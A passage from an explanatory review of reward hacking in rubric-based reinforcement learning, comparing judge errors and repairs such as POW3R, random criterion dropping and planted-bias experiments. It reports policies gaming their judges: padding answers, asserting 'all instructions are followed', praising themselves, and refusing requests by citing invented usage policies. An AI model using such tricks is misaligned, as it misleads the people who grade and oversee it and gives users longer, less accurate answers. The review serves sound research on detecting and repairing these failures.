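| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21% | 2.8× | −0.95 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63% → 75% | 2.4× | −1.65 |
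| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28% | 1.6× | −0.31 |

The exploitation rate started high and rose under the weak judge, while under the strong judge it stayed within the ranges shown, with no upward trend.

The starting values are high partly because the untrained model met only about 29% of the medical rubric weight, which left many unmet criteria that the judge could wrongly pass. If a judge correctly passes about 22% of all criteria and wrongly passes another 10%, roughly a third of its passes are false before training.

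The exploitation rate also rose partly because it is a share, which increases when genuine gains run out, even if the judge keeps giving false credits at the same pace. The weak-judge medical run fits this explanation. The reference panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then drifted down to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept climbing. Even after training with the weak judge, the policy covered more of the rubric than it had at the start.

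HealthBench scores followed a similar course. Under the weak judge, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy lost a quarter of its gain, but by these scores it lost about a fifth. Under the strong judge, scores reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. But they also trained 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the policy on the medical prompts with the weak judge. In both, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

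The rates under the strong judge are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a criterion counts only if all three panel members reject it, but that assumes the panel is right when it is unanimous. In their comparison with medical experts, the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had a macro-F1 of 80.2, about the same as the panel members, so some of its apparent errors may be the panel's. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that model judges were stricter than human experts about whether an answer met a rubric item, probably because they treated partly met items differently. A similarly strict panel would overstate the exploitation rate.

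Having three frontier models grade every answer is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, sample answers, and measure how likely the policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the self-internalization gap is

$$\Delta=\text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

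A Δ near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric. In all four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or more and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under the weak judge, a developer could have used Δ to stop training before the decline. But Δ tracks a rubric score, so it doesn't detect faults that the rubric omits.

In the same test, the untrained model earned 0.75 from the panel with the medical rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. It could already meet most of the criteria when told what they were. This suggests that much of what a model learns from rubric training is what graders reward, rather than new medical knowledge.

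### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 false credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 explained each of the judge's errors in a sentence that didn't mention the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into categories. One criterion from the medical rubrics illustrates the three main kinds of error. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which leads to hemodilution, or thinning of the blood. The answers in the table are invented.

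| Kind of error | Share of false credits | An answer the judge might wrongly pass | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy." | The consequence, hemodilution |
| Implied content taken as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anemia is common in pregnancy because the blood is diluted." | The comparison of plasma with red cells, which the judge has to infer |
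| Loose matching | 29.4% | "Blood volume and heart output both rise in pregnancy." | The claim itself, since the answer only shares its topic |

In nearly all errors of the first kind, the judge checked one required element and skipped another. Only about 3% of all false credits came from miscounting a list, such as accepting two symptoms when the criterion required three.

The grading instructions already required every judge to mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it was missing, except for examples introduced by phrases such as "including". Judges passed partial answers anyway. Stronger models make this mistake too. In a coding example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the criterion required merging similar tests into one reusable test. GPT-5.4, a member of the reference panel here, passed the answer after finding that some of the tests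 followed this rule, even though others didn't.

Whether implied content satisfies a criterion is partly a matter of convention. The default grading prompt of *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric evaluation, explicitly allows an answer to satisfy a criterion through context or tone. A judge that follows this convention would pass the answer about mild anemia, and many doctors would probably agree. Some of these false credits may therefore come from disagreement about how literally to read a criterion.

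### Little sign that exploits moved elsewhere

The mix of errors barely changed during training or between fields. GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each error type were almost the same.

The stability during training is weak evidence about whether repairs move exploits, because nobody repaired anything during a run. The comparison between judges is more informative, since swapping the judge is a repair. If the policy had responded by exploiting other weaknesses, the strong-judge runs should show a different mix of errors, or more exploitation of what the rubric omits. They show neither, and false credits of every kind fell together. Answers also lengthened less under the strong judge, and rubric-free judges recorded a smaller loss of quality (0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine, and 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science).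 So the strong judge seems to have reduced the damage outside the rubric as well as the false credits within it.

This is good evidence against the idea that a repair always pushes the same amount of exploitation somewhere else, but a weaker version of that idea could still be true. Because the categories describe the judge's mistakes and not the policy's behavior, a policy could give up one trick for another and both would count as loose matching. The proportions may also depend mostly on how the criteria are worded, in which case they would stay the same whatever the policy did.

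The strong-judge runs may also have ended too early to show exploits. The panel's score was still at or near its peak at the final checkpoint, so the policy may still have had legitimate ways to gain points. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies for up to 1,200 steps with judges that reason before scoring. Their reference judge's scores rose too, but the policies had learned to refuse requests and cite invented usage policies, which fooled both the training judges and the reference judge.

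### Better by the rubric, worse without it

A good judge did not make the medical answers better overall. The strong-judge medical run produced the reversal mentioned earlier, in which the panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric and the untrained model on 78.4% without it. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Rating without the rubric | Untrained | Trained | Change |
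|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

(The −0.95 given earlier for this run seems to come from GPT-5.4 alone.) Conciseness fell by far the most, so a reader who doesn't mind long answers might consider the overall loss smaller. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste. Each panel member preferred the untrained model on 68 to 73% of prompts, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge.

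The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench conversations, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 and the untrained model won 57% of the comparisons in which both panels had a majority winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but that can't explain the rubric-free ratings, because those judges never saw the rubrics and the policy never trained on them. A simpler explanation is that the answers grew less. They reached 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times on the other medical prompts.

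Mahmoud and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the rubric weight. About half of all the weight was on specific factual statements like the one about plasma volume. After training, answers earned 42.5% of the presence-based weight, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the remaining weight, down from 51.6%.

The largest gains were on criteria that take little knowledge to meet. The share earned on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, and on merely mentioning a topic from 35.0% to 58.4%. The share rose less on specific factual statements, from 21.1% to 33.7%, and fell on criteria that forbid something, from 59.4% to 53.0%. This is roughly what one would expect if the model learns to earn the easiest points first.

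The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, to avoid mistaking hard prompts for bad answers. As answers met more presence-based criteria, they became longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was not correlated with the number of these criteria met (−0.01), so the answers seem to have gained errors mostly because they made more claims.

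These correlations fit the explanation but don't establish it. No run used a more balanced rubric for comparison, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes part of the reversal to the weighted sum instead.

The imbalance was also partly deliberate. Li and colleagues left penalties out of their rubrics because a policy trained without them scored higher on HealthBench (66.2 versus 63.2). They attribute the difference to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria. But HealthBench's rubrics also lean toward presence-based criteria, so the benchmark tends to reward the coverage that such rubrics encourage. HealthBench scores also rose in the strong-judge medical run, even though rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model. A developer who picks the rubric with the best HealthBench score could easily make this problem worse.

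### What tightening could repair

Tightening could plausibly reduce all three kinds of judge error, but each fix has a drawback.

The instruction to check every part of a compound criterion had not been enough, so the obvious next step is to split these criteria. Dixit and Hosseini (2026) tested this in *Are We Grading Properly?* using HealthBench Professional, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics. They split criteria that required "all of the following", gave each part an equal share of the points, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Scores rose by 18.9 points on the affected conversations, because answers now earned credit for the parts they contained. When they split criteria that required "at least one of the following", scores fell by 8 to 16 points.

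Splitting a criterion therefore stops a judge from giving full marks for a partial answer, but it also drops the requirement that the parts appear together. A policy can then skip the hard part and make up the points elsewhere. Splitting didn't change the ranking of the six models that Dixit and Hosseini compared, but that is weak evidence that it is harmless in training, which depends on small differences between answers to the same prompt.

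If the judge gives credit for claims an answer only implies, a developer could require the answer to state them explicitly. The judge would have less to infer, but the policy would also be rewarded for spelling out everything a reader could work out, and the answers in these runs were already too long. Loose matching is the hardest problem to fix by rewording the criteria. The plasma criterion already names the exact claim, and a judge that accepts anything on the same topic may keep doing so under stricter wording.

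Experiments that reworded rubrics outside training have had mixed results. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context to a rubric significantly improved agreement between model judges and humans, though the effect depended on the field and the judge. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but the study detected no improvement in their agreement with human experts. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved.

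Tighter wording could lower the exploitation rate by bringing the training judge and the reference panel into agreement, without making either more accurate. A lower rate after a repair therefore doesn't necessarily mean the grading has become more accurate.

Tightening the criteria could also fix less under the strong judge. The panel unanimously rejected only about a fifth of the new credits in medicine, and the losses in accuracy, relevance and conciseness came largely from text that no criterion penalized. A criterion on plasma volume, however strictly worded, won't penalize a false claim three paragraphs later.

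Mahmoud and colleagues did not test any changes to the rubric. They suggest doing so next by reweighting the categories of criteria, adding negative criteria aimed at specific faults, and updating rubrics during training.

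## Changing only the weights: informative criteria, random dropping and a planted bias

Reweighting is the easiest repair because it needs no new criteria, rewording or better judge. But no weights help when a mixture of exploits matches the honest answer on every criterion. Developers rarely know whether this is the case, so they need experiments that change only the weights. Two sets of training experiments from 2026 come close to this. In most of these experiments, the new weights delayed exploits or reduced their harm, but in none did they clearly remove an exploit that the policy had already learned to use.

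### Nominal weight and actual influence

The weight a developer assigns to a criterion can differ a lot from the criterion's influence on training. One reason is that, under GRPO, a criterion has no influence when all the responses in a group get the same verdict on it. To measure how common this is, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, sampled groups of responses from two models that had not yet trained on the rubrics and had a judge grade every criterion. Depending on the model and dataset, 17 to 26% of the criteria were met by every response in a group, and another 20 to 33% were met by none. About half of the highest-weighted criteria had no influence for this reason, and a criterion's weight was essentially unrelated to how much its verdicts varied.

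Later in training, responses tie mostly because they all score well. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) looked at groups in which every response earned the same reward. In 95.5% of them, all the responses scored at least 0.8.

A criterion's influence also depends on how well the judge can tell whether a response meets it. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measure this by a criterion's reward gain,

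$$\Delta_k=\bar d_k^{\,\text{met}}-\bar d_k^{\,\text{unmet}}$$

which is the judge's average score for responses that really meet criterion *k* minus its average score for those that don't. Meeting the criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to *w<sub>k</sub>*Δ<sub>k</sub>, not *w<sub>k</sub>* alone. With yes-or-no verdicts, the two averages are simply the judge's pass rates.

Suppose a judge passes 95% of the responses that state the right dose and 5% of those that don't. On a separate criterion for organization, it passes 95% of well-organized responses and 65% of badly organized ones. The differences, or gains, are 0.90 and 0.30, so with equal weights, stating the right dose is worth three times as much on average as being well organized. Fan and colleagues call this reward gain imbalance.

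A developer could triple the weight on organization to balance it with the other criteria, but this would also triple the effect of the judge's mistakes about organization. Fan and colleagues tested a similar correction, using the true labels to give every criterion the same gain. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

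Using the importance weights supplied with one of the datasets lowered the share of correct rankings in four of ten comparisons and raised it in four. But the ranking treated as correct was based on how many criteria each response met, which favored equal weights.

Limiting the influence of any single criterion worked better. Fan and colleagues clipped the judge's scores to a range estimated from each group, then trained a model on writing prompts with three random seeds per condition. The model's score on a separate writing benchmark rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with unclipped scores and 52.2 with clipped ones. However, clipping is not pure reweighting, because it changes how scores become a reward. It may also help less with yes-or-no verdicts, which are already bounded.

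Reward gains also change during training. As a policy learns to fool the judge on a criterion, the judge passes more responses that don't meet the criterion, so the gain shrinks while the nominal weight stays the same. Eventually the weight mostly rewards responses that the judge passes by mistake. A method that adjusts weights using only the judge's verdicts cannot detect this.

### Favoring the criteria that separate responses

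The method of Tyagi and colleagues, POW3R, shifts weight toward criteria on which a group's responses differ. After each pass through the training prompts, it calculates the share *p* of responses that met each criterion and the standard deviation of the verdicts, √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This spread is zero when all the responses agree and largest, at 0.5, when they split evenly. POW3R then sets a target for the factor by which it multiplies the criterion's weight:

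$$\hat a_j=\text{clip}\left(0.5+0.5\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g},\ 0.67,\ 1.5\right)$$

Here *g<sub>j</sub>* is the criterion's spread, with a tiny constant added for stability, and *ḡ* is the weighted average spread in its category, such as truthfulness or style. Clipping keeps the factor between 0.67 and 1.5. After each pass, the actual factor moves a fifth of the way toward the target. POW3R then rescales the weights so that each category keeps the same total weight.

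The table applies the target factors to three invented criteria in one category, which start with equal weights and are graded on 16 responses.

| Criterion | Responses that meet it | Spread | Target factor | Share of weight, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 16 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 33% → 21% |
| B | 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 33% → 44% |
| C | 2 of 16 | 0.33 | 1.09 | 33% → 35% |

Taking weight from A has no direct effect, because every response meets it. Raising the weights of B and C by the same proportion wouldn't matter either, since GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Within a single category, POW3R changes training only through the ratio between the weights of B and C, which goes from 1 to about 1.28. It raises the weight of criteria that split the group evenly, relative to those that nearly every response meets or fails. When a rubric has several categories,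 it also strengthens the few informative criteria in a category where most criteria have no influence.

Tyagi and colleagues trained three small models on a set of 10,000 image tasks and three on HealthBench, averaging three runs per condition. On HealthBench's hard prompts, Qwen3-4B scored 28.0 before training, 29.6 after training with an ordinary weighted sum, and 32.7 with POW3R. Giving the categories equal weight, without POW3R's factors, accounted for 0.9 of POW3R's 3.1-point gain over the ordinary sum. Across all models and measures, POW3R came first in 24 of 30 comparisons. In one image-task setting, it reached the same validation scores as the ordinary sum in 2.5 to 3.5 times fewer steps.

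*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) also found that POW3R beat plain GRPO, by about 0.9 points on average rubric scores. The paper proposes a rival weighting method that predicts from a criterion's text how difficult the criterion is and how well it separates responses. This method scored 0.8 points higher than POW3R and produced shorter responses than plain GRPO.

These results show that POW3R raises a policy's rubric scores, but the experiments weren't designed to detect exploits. Tyagi and colleagues took each method's test scores from the checkpoint with the best validation score, so those scores would not show a later decline. In the one image-task setting where they plotted validation scores, POW3R stayed ahead throughout training, but the plot used the same kind of rubric score. Their evaluation judge, GPT-5.4-mini, came from the same model family as the training judge,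 GPT-5.4-nano, and may share its errors.

The POW3R paper acknowledges that any consistent bias in the judge's verdicts carries over into the weights. This could matter most while an exploit is spreading. When half the responses use a trick that fools the judge on some criterion, the verdicts on that criterion have the largest possible spread, and POW3R raises its weight.

### Dropping criteria at random

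Rubric Dropout, the method of Yang and colleagues, spreads the optimization pressure instead. For each prompt, every training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses, and the judge grades them on the full rubric.
2. The training code drops a random fraction *f* of the criteria but always keeps at least three. All 16 responses share the same reduced rubric.
3. The code computes each reward as the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the response meets, and GRPO compares the rewards as usual.
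4. When the same prompt comes up again, the code draws a new random subset.

The responses share the same subset so that none scores higher just because its rubric was easier. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, and evaluation always uses the full rubric.

Yang and colleagues analyze how dropping affects a response's lead over its group. Let δ<sub>k,i</sub> be response *i*'s verdict on criterion *k* minus the group's average verdict. On the full rubric, the response's lead is *u<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>*δ<sub>k,i</sub>. If each criterion has an independent chance *f* of being dropped, the lead on the reduced rubric, *ũ<sub>i</sub>*, has mean and variance

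$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u_i]=(1-f)\,u_i,\qquad \text{Var}[\tilde u_i]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

Suppose half the group meets each criterion, so that meeting one gives δ = 0.5. Response P gets its whole lead from one criterion of weight 10, and response Q from ten criteria of weight 1 each. Both lead by 5 on the full rubric and by an average of 2.5 when *f* is one half. But P's lead is 5 on half the steps and 0 on the others, so its standard deviation is 2.5, while Q's is 0.8. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of exploits that depend on one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. They present this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

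The same formulas suggest why random dropping might not remove an exploit. The average lead keeps its sign, so a response that wins on the full rubric still wins on average, at least before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A long, padded answer that gains a few points on many criteria is similar to Q, so the noise from dropping barely affects it.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, graded the model's answers to HealthBench's hard prompts, which have different criteria from the training rubrics. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600, well after the unrepaired policy peaked.

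| Medical run | Reference score | Overclaimed criteria | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 28.2 | 40.4% | 98.0 |
| POW3R | 27.0 | 42.2% | 97.7 |
| 20% dropped | 28.7 | 39.5% | 97.7 |
| 30% dropped | 29.2 | 38.9% | 97.8 |
| 40% dropped | 28.5 | 38.5% | 97.6 |
| 50% dropped | 30.1 | 37.2% | 97.6 |
| 60% dropped | 27.7 | 37.8% | 97.3 |

Dropping half the criteria gave the best result but was only a partial fix. The policy's reference score still fell after peaking at 31.5, and more than nine tenths of the overclaims remained. At step 600, the training judge passed 87% of the criteria, while the reference judge passed only 52%.

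With 60% of the criteria dropped, both the reference score and overclaims were lower than with no repair, so fewer overclaims don't guarantee better answers. Yang and colleagues think the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. This run's last evaluation was at step 540, so its average misses some late steps, when scores tend to be lower.

The benefit was larger in science, where dropping half the criteria raised the average reference score from 50.4 to 57.4 and cut overclaims from 37.3% to 29.5%. But the science policy's score also fell by 16.4 points from its peak to step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropping.

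Dropping criteria seems to do more than delay the same decline by slowing training, although the evidence comes from one run per condition. Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data, both without dropping and with half the criteria dropped, and the gap between them persisted. When they compared the policies at equal rates of overclaiming after the first pass, the policy trained with dropping had a higher reference score at every point in medicine, by 0.2 to 2.5 points, and at nearly every point in science.

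The gains were largest on criteria that require substantive content. In medicine, the share of context-awareness criteria that the reference judge passed rose from 31.3% to 44.0%, while communication barely changed, from 35.4% to 35.9%. Late in the science run without dropping, the policy's answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit. Answers from policies trained with dropping stayed more varied.

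### How far to trust the comparison

POW3R did worse than no repair, perhaps because it puts more weight on criteria the policy is learning to exploit, as Yang and colleagues also suggest. Its best checkpoint scored 31.0, almost the same as the unrepaired policy's 31.2, so the difference arose after the peak. This result doesn't contradict the positive results of Tyagi and colleagues, whose test scores come from the best checkpoints. They also used a learning rate about a third as high, so their policies may not have trained hard enough to decline.

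Yang and colleagues tested a modified version of POW3R. The medical rubrics had no category labels, so this version did not balance between categories. It also updated the factors immediately at every step, while the original changes them gradually between passes. Immediate updates react more strongly to chance variation in a single group, which might have made the method less stable.

Chance could also explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues ran only one condition twice, the 4B medical policy with half the criteria dropped. Its two runs had average reference scores of 26.2 and 23.1, so only one improved on the single run without dropping, which scored 23.2. The 3.1-point difference between two runs with the same settings is larger than POW3R's 1.2-point deficit or the 8B policy's gain of about 2 points from dropping.

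The case for dropping criteria rests more on consistency. Yang and colleagues trained policies of three sizes in two fields, dropping 30% or 50% of the criteria. The average reference score was higher than without dropping in 11 of the 12 comparisons and equal in the other. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the 30% and 50% runs for each size and field share a baseline. Still, chance is unlikely to produce this pattern, and the 7-point gain in science is more than twice the difference between the repeated runs.

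Both methods come largely from researchers at Scale AI, and the two papers share two authors, including Tyagi, so the negative result for POW3R probably doesn't reflect hostility to the method. However, no independent group has confirmed either the harm from POW3R or the benefit from random dropping.

### Dropping near-duplicates together

Random dropping works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. One medical rubric concerns nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. Three of its criteria, in different ways, reward an answer for explaining that the injury becomes less common after age five. If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. The rest of the time, a policy can still earn points by making that statement.

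Yang and colleagues found, on a small sample of science responses, that dropping half the criteria removed only about 20% of the variation in reward, because the remaining criteria overlapped so much with the dropped ones. They therefore used a text-similarity model to group criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a block. If the three criteria form one block, they disappear together half the time.

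Block dropping had higher reference scores than ordinary dropping in all six combinations of field and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, with fewer overclaims. But the 2.8-point gain, which is for the 4B medical policy, depends on which runs are compared. Yang and colleagues compared the later run of each method, where block dropping scored 25.9 and ordinary dropping 23.1. In the earlier runs, block dropping scored 25.1 and ordinary dropping 26.2.

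The idea also applies to fixed weights. If three criteria reward the same behavior, lowering the weight of one leaves most of the reward in place, so a developer should check for near-duplicates before concluding that a lower weight had no effect.

### A planted bias

In these runs nobody knew in advance which exploits the policy would find, so nobody could adjust the weight on a particular one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting an exploit themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

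$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

where *J*<sub>clean</sub> is an ordinary judge's rubric score between 0 and 1. A second judge sets *b* to 1 if the response has some irrelevant feature and 0 if not. The strength α acts like the weight of a useless criterion. The clean score isn't perfect, since the ordinary judge has biases of its own, but on a small sample it differed from human scores by an average of 0.095.

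Wang and colleagues planted four features: particular words, a warm tone with blessing phrases, praise for the response itself, and a rigid format. They trained Qwen3-4B with α = 0.5 on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, with one feature per run. They date the onset of exploitation to the step at which two measures have both passed a threshold: the average gap between the biased and clean rewards, and the share of top-scoring responses that have the feature. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most common result.

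| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | none | |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none | |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps, where a good response is one with a clean score above 0.5. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses. Within each dataset, the policy learned to exploit a feature sooner when its odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good responses, training reinforces it along with whatever made those responses good.

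This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In reruns of two settings with α = 0.3, the HealthBench words had a lower odds ratio than the VerInstruct format (0.79 versus 0.88) but a much earlier onset (133 versus 316). At α = 1.0, the order also contradicted the explanation. So the odds ratio may be useful for comparing exploits within a dataset, but not between datasets.

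In two of the eight settings, the policy never exploited the planted feature, even though the bonus for it was worth half the range of the clean score. Lack of ability was probably not the main reason, because when Wang and colleagues asked the model directly for each feature, it produced the tone 98.7% of the time and the format 66% of the time. They think the features were too rare in ordinary responses on those datasets for the policy to discover them during training, and they expect it would in longer runs.

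Where the exploits appeared, they reduced the model's benchmark score relative to normal training. Training on HealthBench without a planted feature raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1, and training with the bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4.

### What a smaller weight does

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with α at 0.3 and 1.0 to test the effect of the weight. The table also shows when the feature reached a given prevalence.

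| | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench words: onset step | 133 | 91 | 70 |
| HealthBench words: 20% prevalence | 139 | 93 | 80 |
| HealthBench words: 60% prevalence | 168 | 111 | 100 |
| VerInstruct format: onset step | 316 | 301 | 262 |
| VerInstruct format: 20% prevalence | 171 | 171 | 169 |
| VerInstruct format: 30% prevalence | 311 | 311 | 312 |

The policy exploited the feature at every bonus strength. On HealthBench, cutting the bonus from 1.0 to 0.3 delayed the onset of the exploit by 63 steps. But once the words reached 20% prevalence, they took only 29 steps to reach 60%, compared with 20 steps at the highest strength.

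Some of the delay may come from how Wang and colleagues measure it. The average gap between the two rewards equals α times the share of responses with the feature. If the thresholds stayed the same, a gap of 0.1 would require a third of responses to have the feature at α = 0.3, but a tenth at α = 1.0. They also define prevalence among responses that score at least 0.99 with the bonus included, and a larger bonus puts more responses with the feature in that group.

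The VerInstruct results suggest that the apparent effect of the bonus's strength depends on what is measured. The onset moved by 54 steps, but the format spread at almost exactly the same pace at all three strengths. It may have spread for some reason other than the bonus, such as the ordinary judge preferring structured answers. Ruling this out would require tracking the format in a run with no bonus.

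GRPO itself offers a reason why a smaller weight has so little effect. Suppose a share *p* of the responses in a group have the planted feature, the feature is unrelated to quality, and the clean scores have standard deviation *s*. The average advantage of the responses with the feature is then

$$\hat A=\frac{\alpha(1-p)}{\sqrt{\alpha^2p(1-p)+s^2}}$$

If a quarter of the responses have the feature and *s* is 0.2, the advantage is 0.94 at α = 0.3 and 1.57 at α = 1.0. More than tripling the bonus increases the advantage by only about two thirds. If all the responses have the same clean score, *s* is zero and α cancels out, leaving an advantage of 1.73.

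Lowering the weight should therefore help most early in training, when responses still differ in real quality. As more responses meet all the legitimate criteria, those criteria stop distinguishing them, and even a lightly weighted exploit can determine which responses training reinforces.

A lower weight can remove an exploit that reduces the clean score. If the exploit reduces the clean score by 0.2, using it still raises the total reward when the bonus is 0.3, but not when the bonus is 0.1. An exploit that doesn't reduce the clean score, such as ending a medical answer with "feel free to ask", raises the total at any positive weight. Self-praise would have been a better test of an exploit that reduces the clean score, since it was much more common in bad responses, but Wang and colleagues did not vary its strength.

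They also didn't test small weights. Their lowest bonus, 0.3, is about nine times what one criterion is worth in a rubric with 30 equally weighted criteria. A free exploit worth only 0.03 might spread so slowly that a normal training run would end first, which would be good enough for many developers.

Setting a weight to zero removes the direct reward for an exploit if the developer knows which criterion is responsible and no near-duplicate remains. But it also removes the reward for meeting that criterion honestly, and it isn't always enough. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reweighted a clinical rubric by hand, setting some weights to zero, and the result was no better.

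## Adding criteria that forbid known exploits

When new weights don't stop an exploit, a developer can add a criterion that forbids it. Two training projects from 2025 did this after their policies began to praise their own answers. Both reported that it worked, but neither published a measurement of the effect. An experiment from October 2026 measured the effect of adding criteria against padding and false claims to a weighted sum. The trained policies still won fewer than half of their comparisons with the untrained model.

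### Self-evaluation that misled the judge

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Its method, RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning), uses one fine-tuned model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to judge the responses. During early runs, the policy started adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving high rewards.

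He and colleagues added the same two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean response, "without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other requires a complete one, "so that the last sentence of the response is not cut off". The completeness criterion probably helps because a policy that keeps assessing and rewriting its answer eventually reaches the length limit.

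The reward in RIFL is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. A response that violates either new criterion therefore gets 0, even if it meets all the others.

The paper claims that the two criteria "fully address this issue", but the published evidence is one pair of responses to a teacher who wants up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy trained without the criteria explains after each joke which requirements it meets, then revises the second joke and reprints the whole set several times. The policy trained with them writes five jokes and stops. He et al. describe this as a general tendency, but they don't count how often either policy evaluated itself.

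So the behavior probably did stop, at least in its obvious form, but the answers may not have improved. The teacher wanted about half of the jokes to involve fruit or vegetables, and all five jokes in the clean response do. If the rubric covered that instruction, a correct judge would have given that response a reward of zero.

He et al. also changed the judge between their early experiments and the final method. They fine-tuned it on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with human labels from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini (0.723). They illustrate the effect with a prompt that asks for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the original judge counts its own exclamation points and rewrites the invitation repeatedly, while the one trained with the fine-tuned judge writes it once, but with ten exclamation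 points.

He et al. don't state whether the run with the original judge included the two new criteria. If it did, the criteria failed in that run, perhaps because the same judge that the self-evaluation misled also had to apply them. Otherwise, the run didn't test them.

The only ablation with numbers tests the aggregation rule. The table gives the percentage of responses that met every criterion on AdvancedIF, a benchmark of 1,645 prompts with rubrics written by human experts. The judge is o3-mini.

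| Policy | Single-turn instructions | Multi-turn conversations | System prompts | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Half all-or-nothing, half fractional | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

At least one number for the mixed reward must be wrong, because its three category scores average 52.8. The all-or-nothing reward has the best average, and He and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the benchmark also counts only responses that meet every criterion. With the fractional reward, breaking the ban on self-evaluation loses a response only one criterion's share of the points. The paper doesn't report whether self-evaluation returned in that run. If it did, that would show that the ban depends on the all-or-nothing reward.

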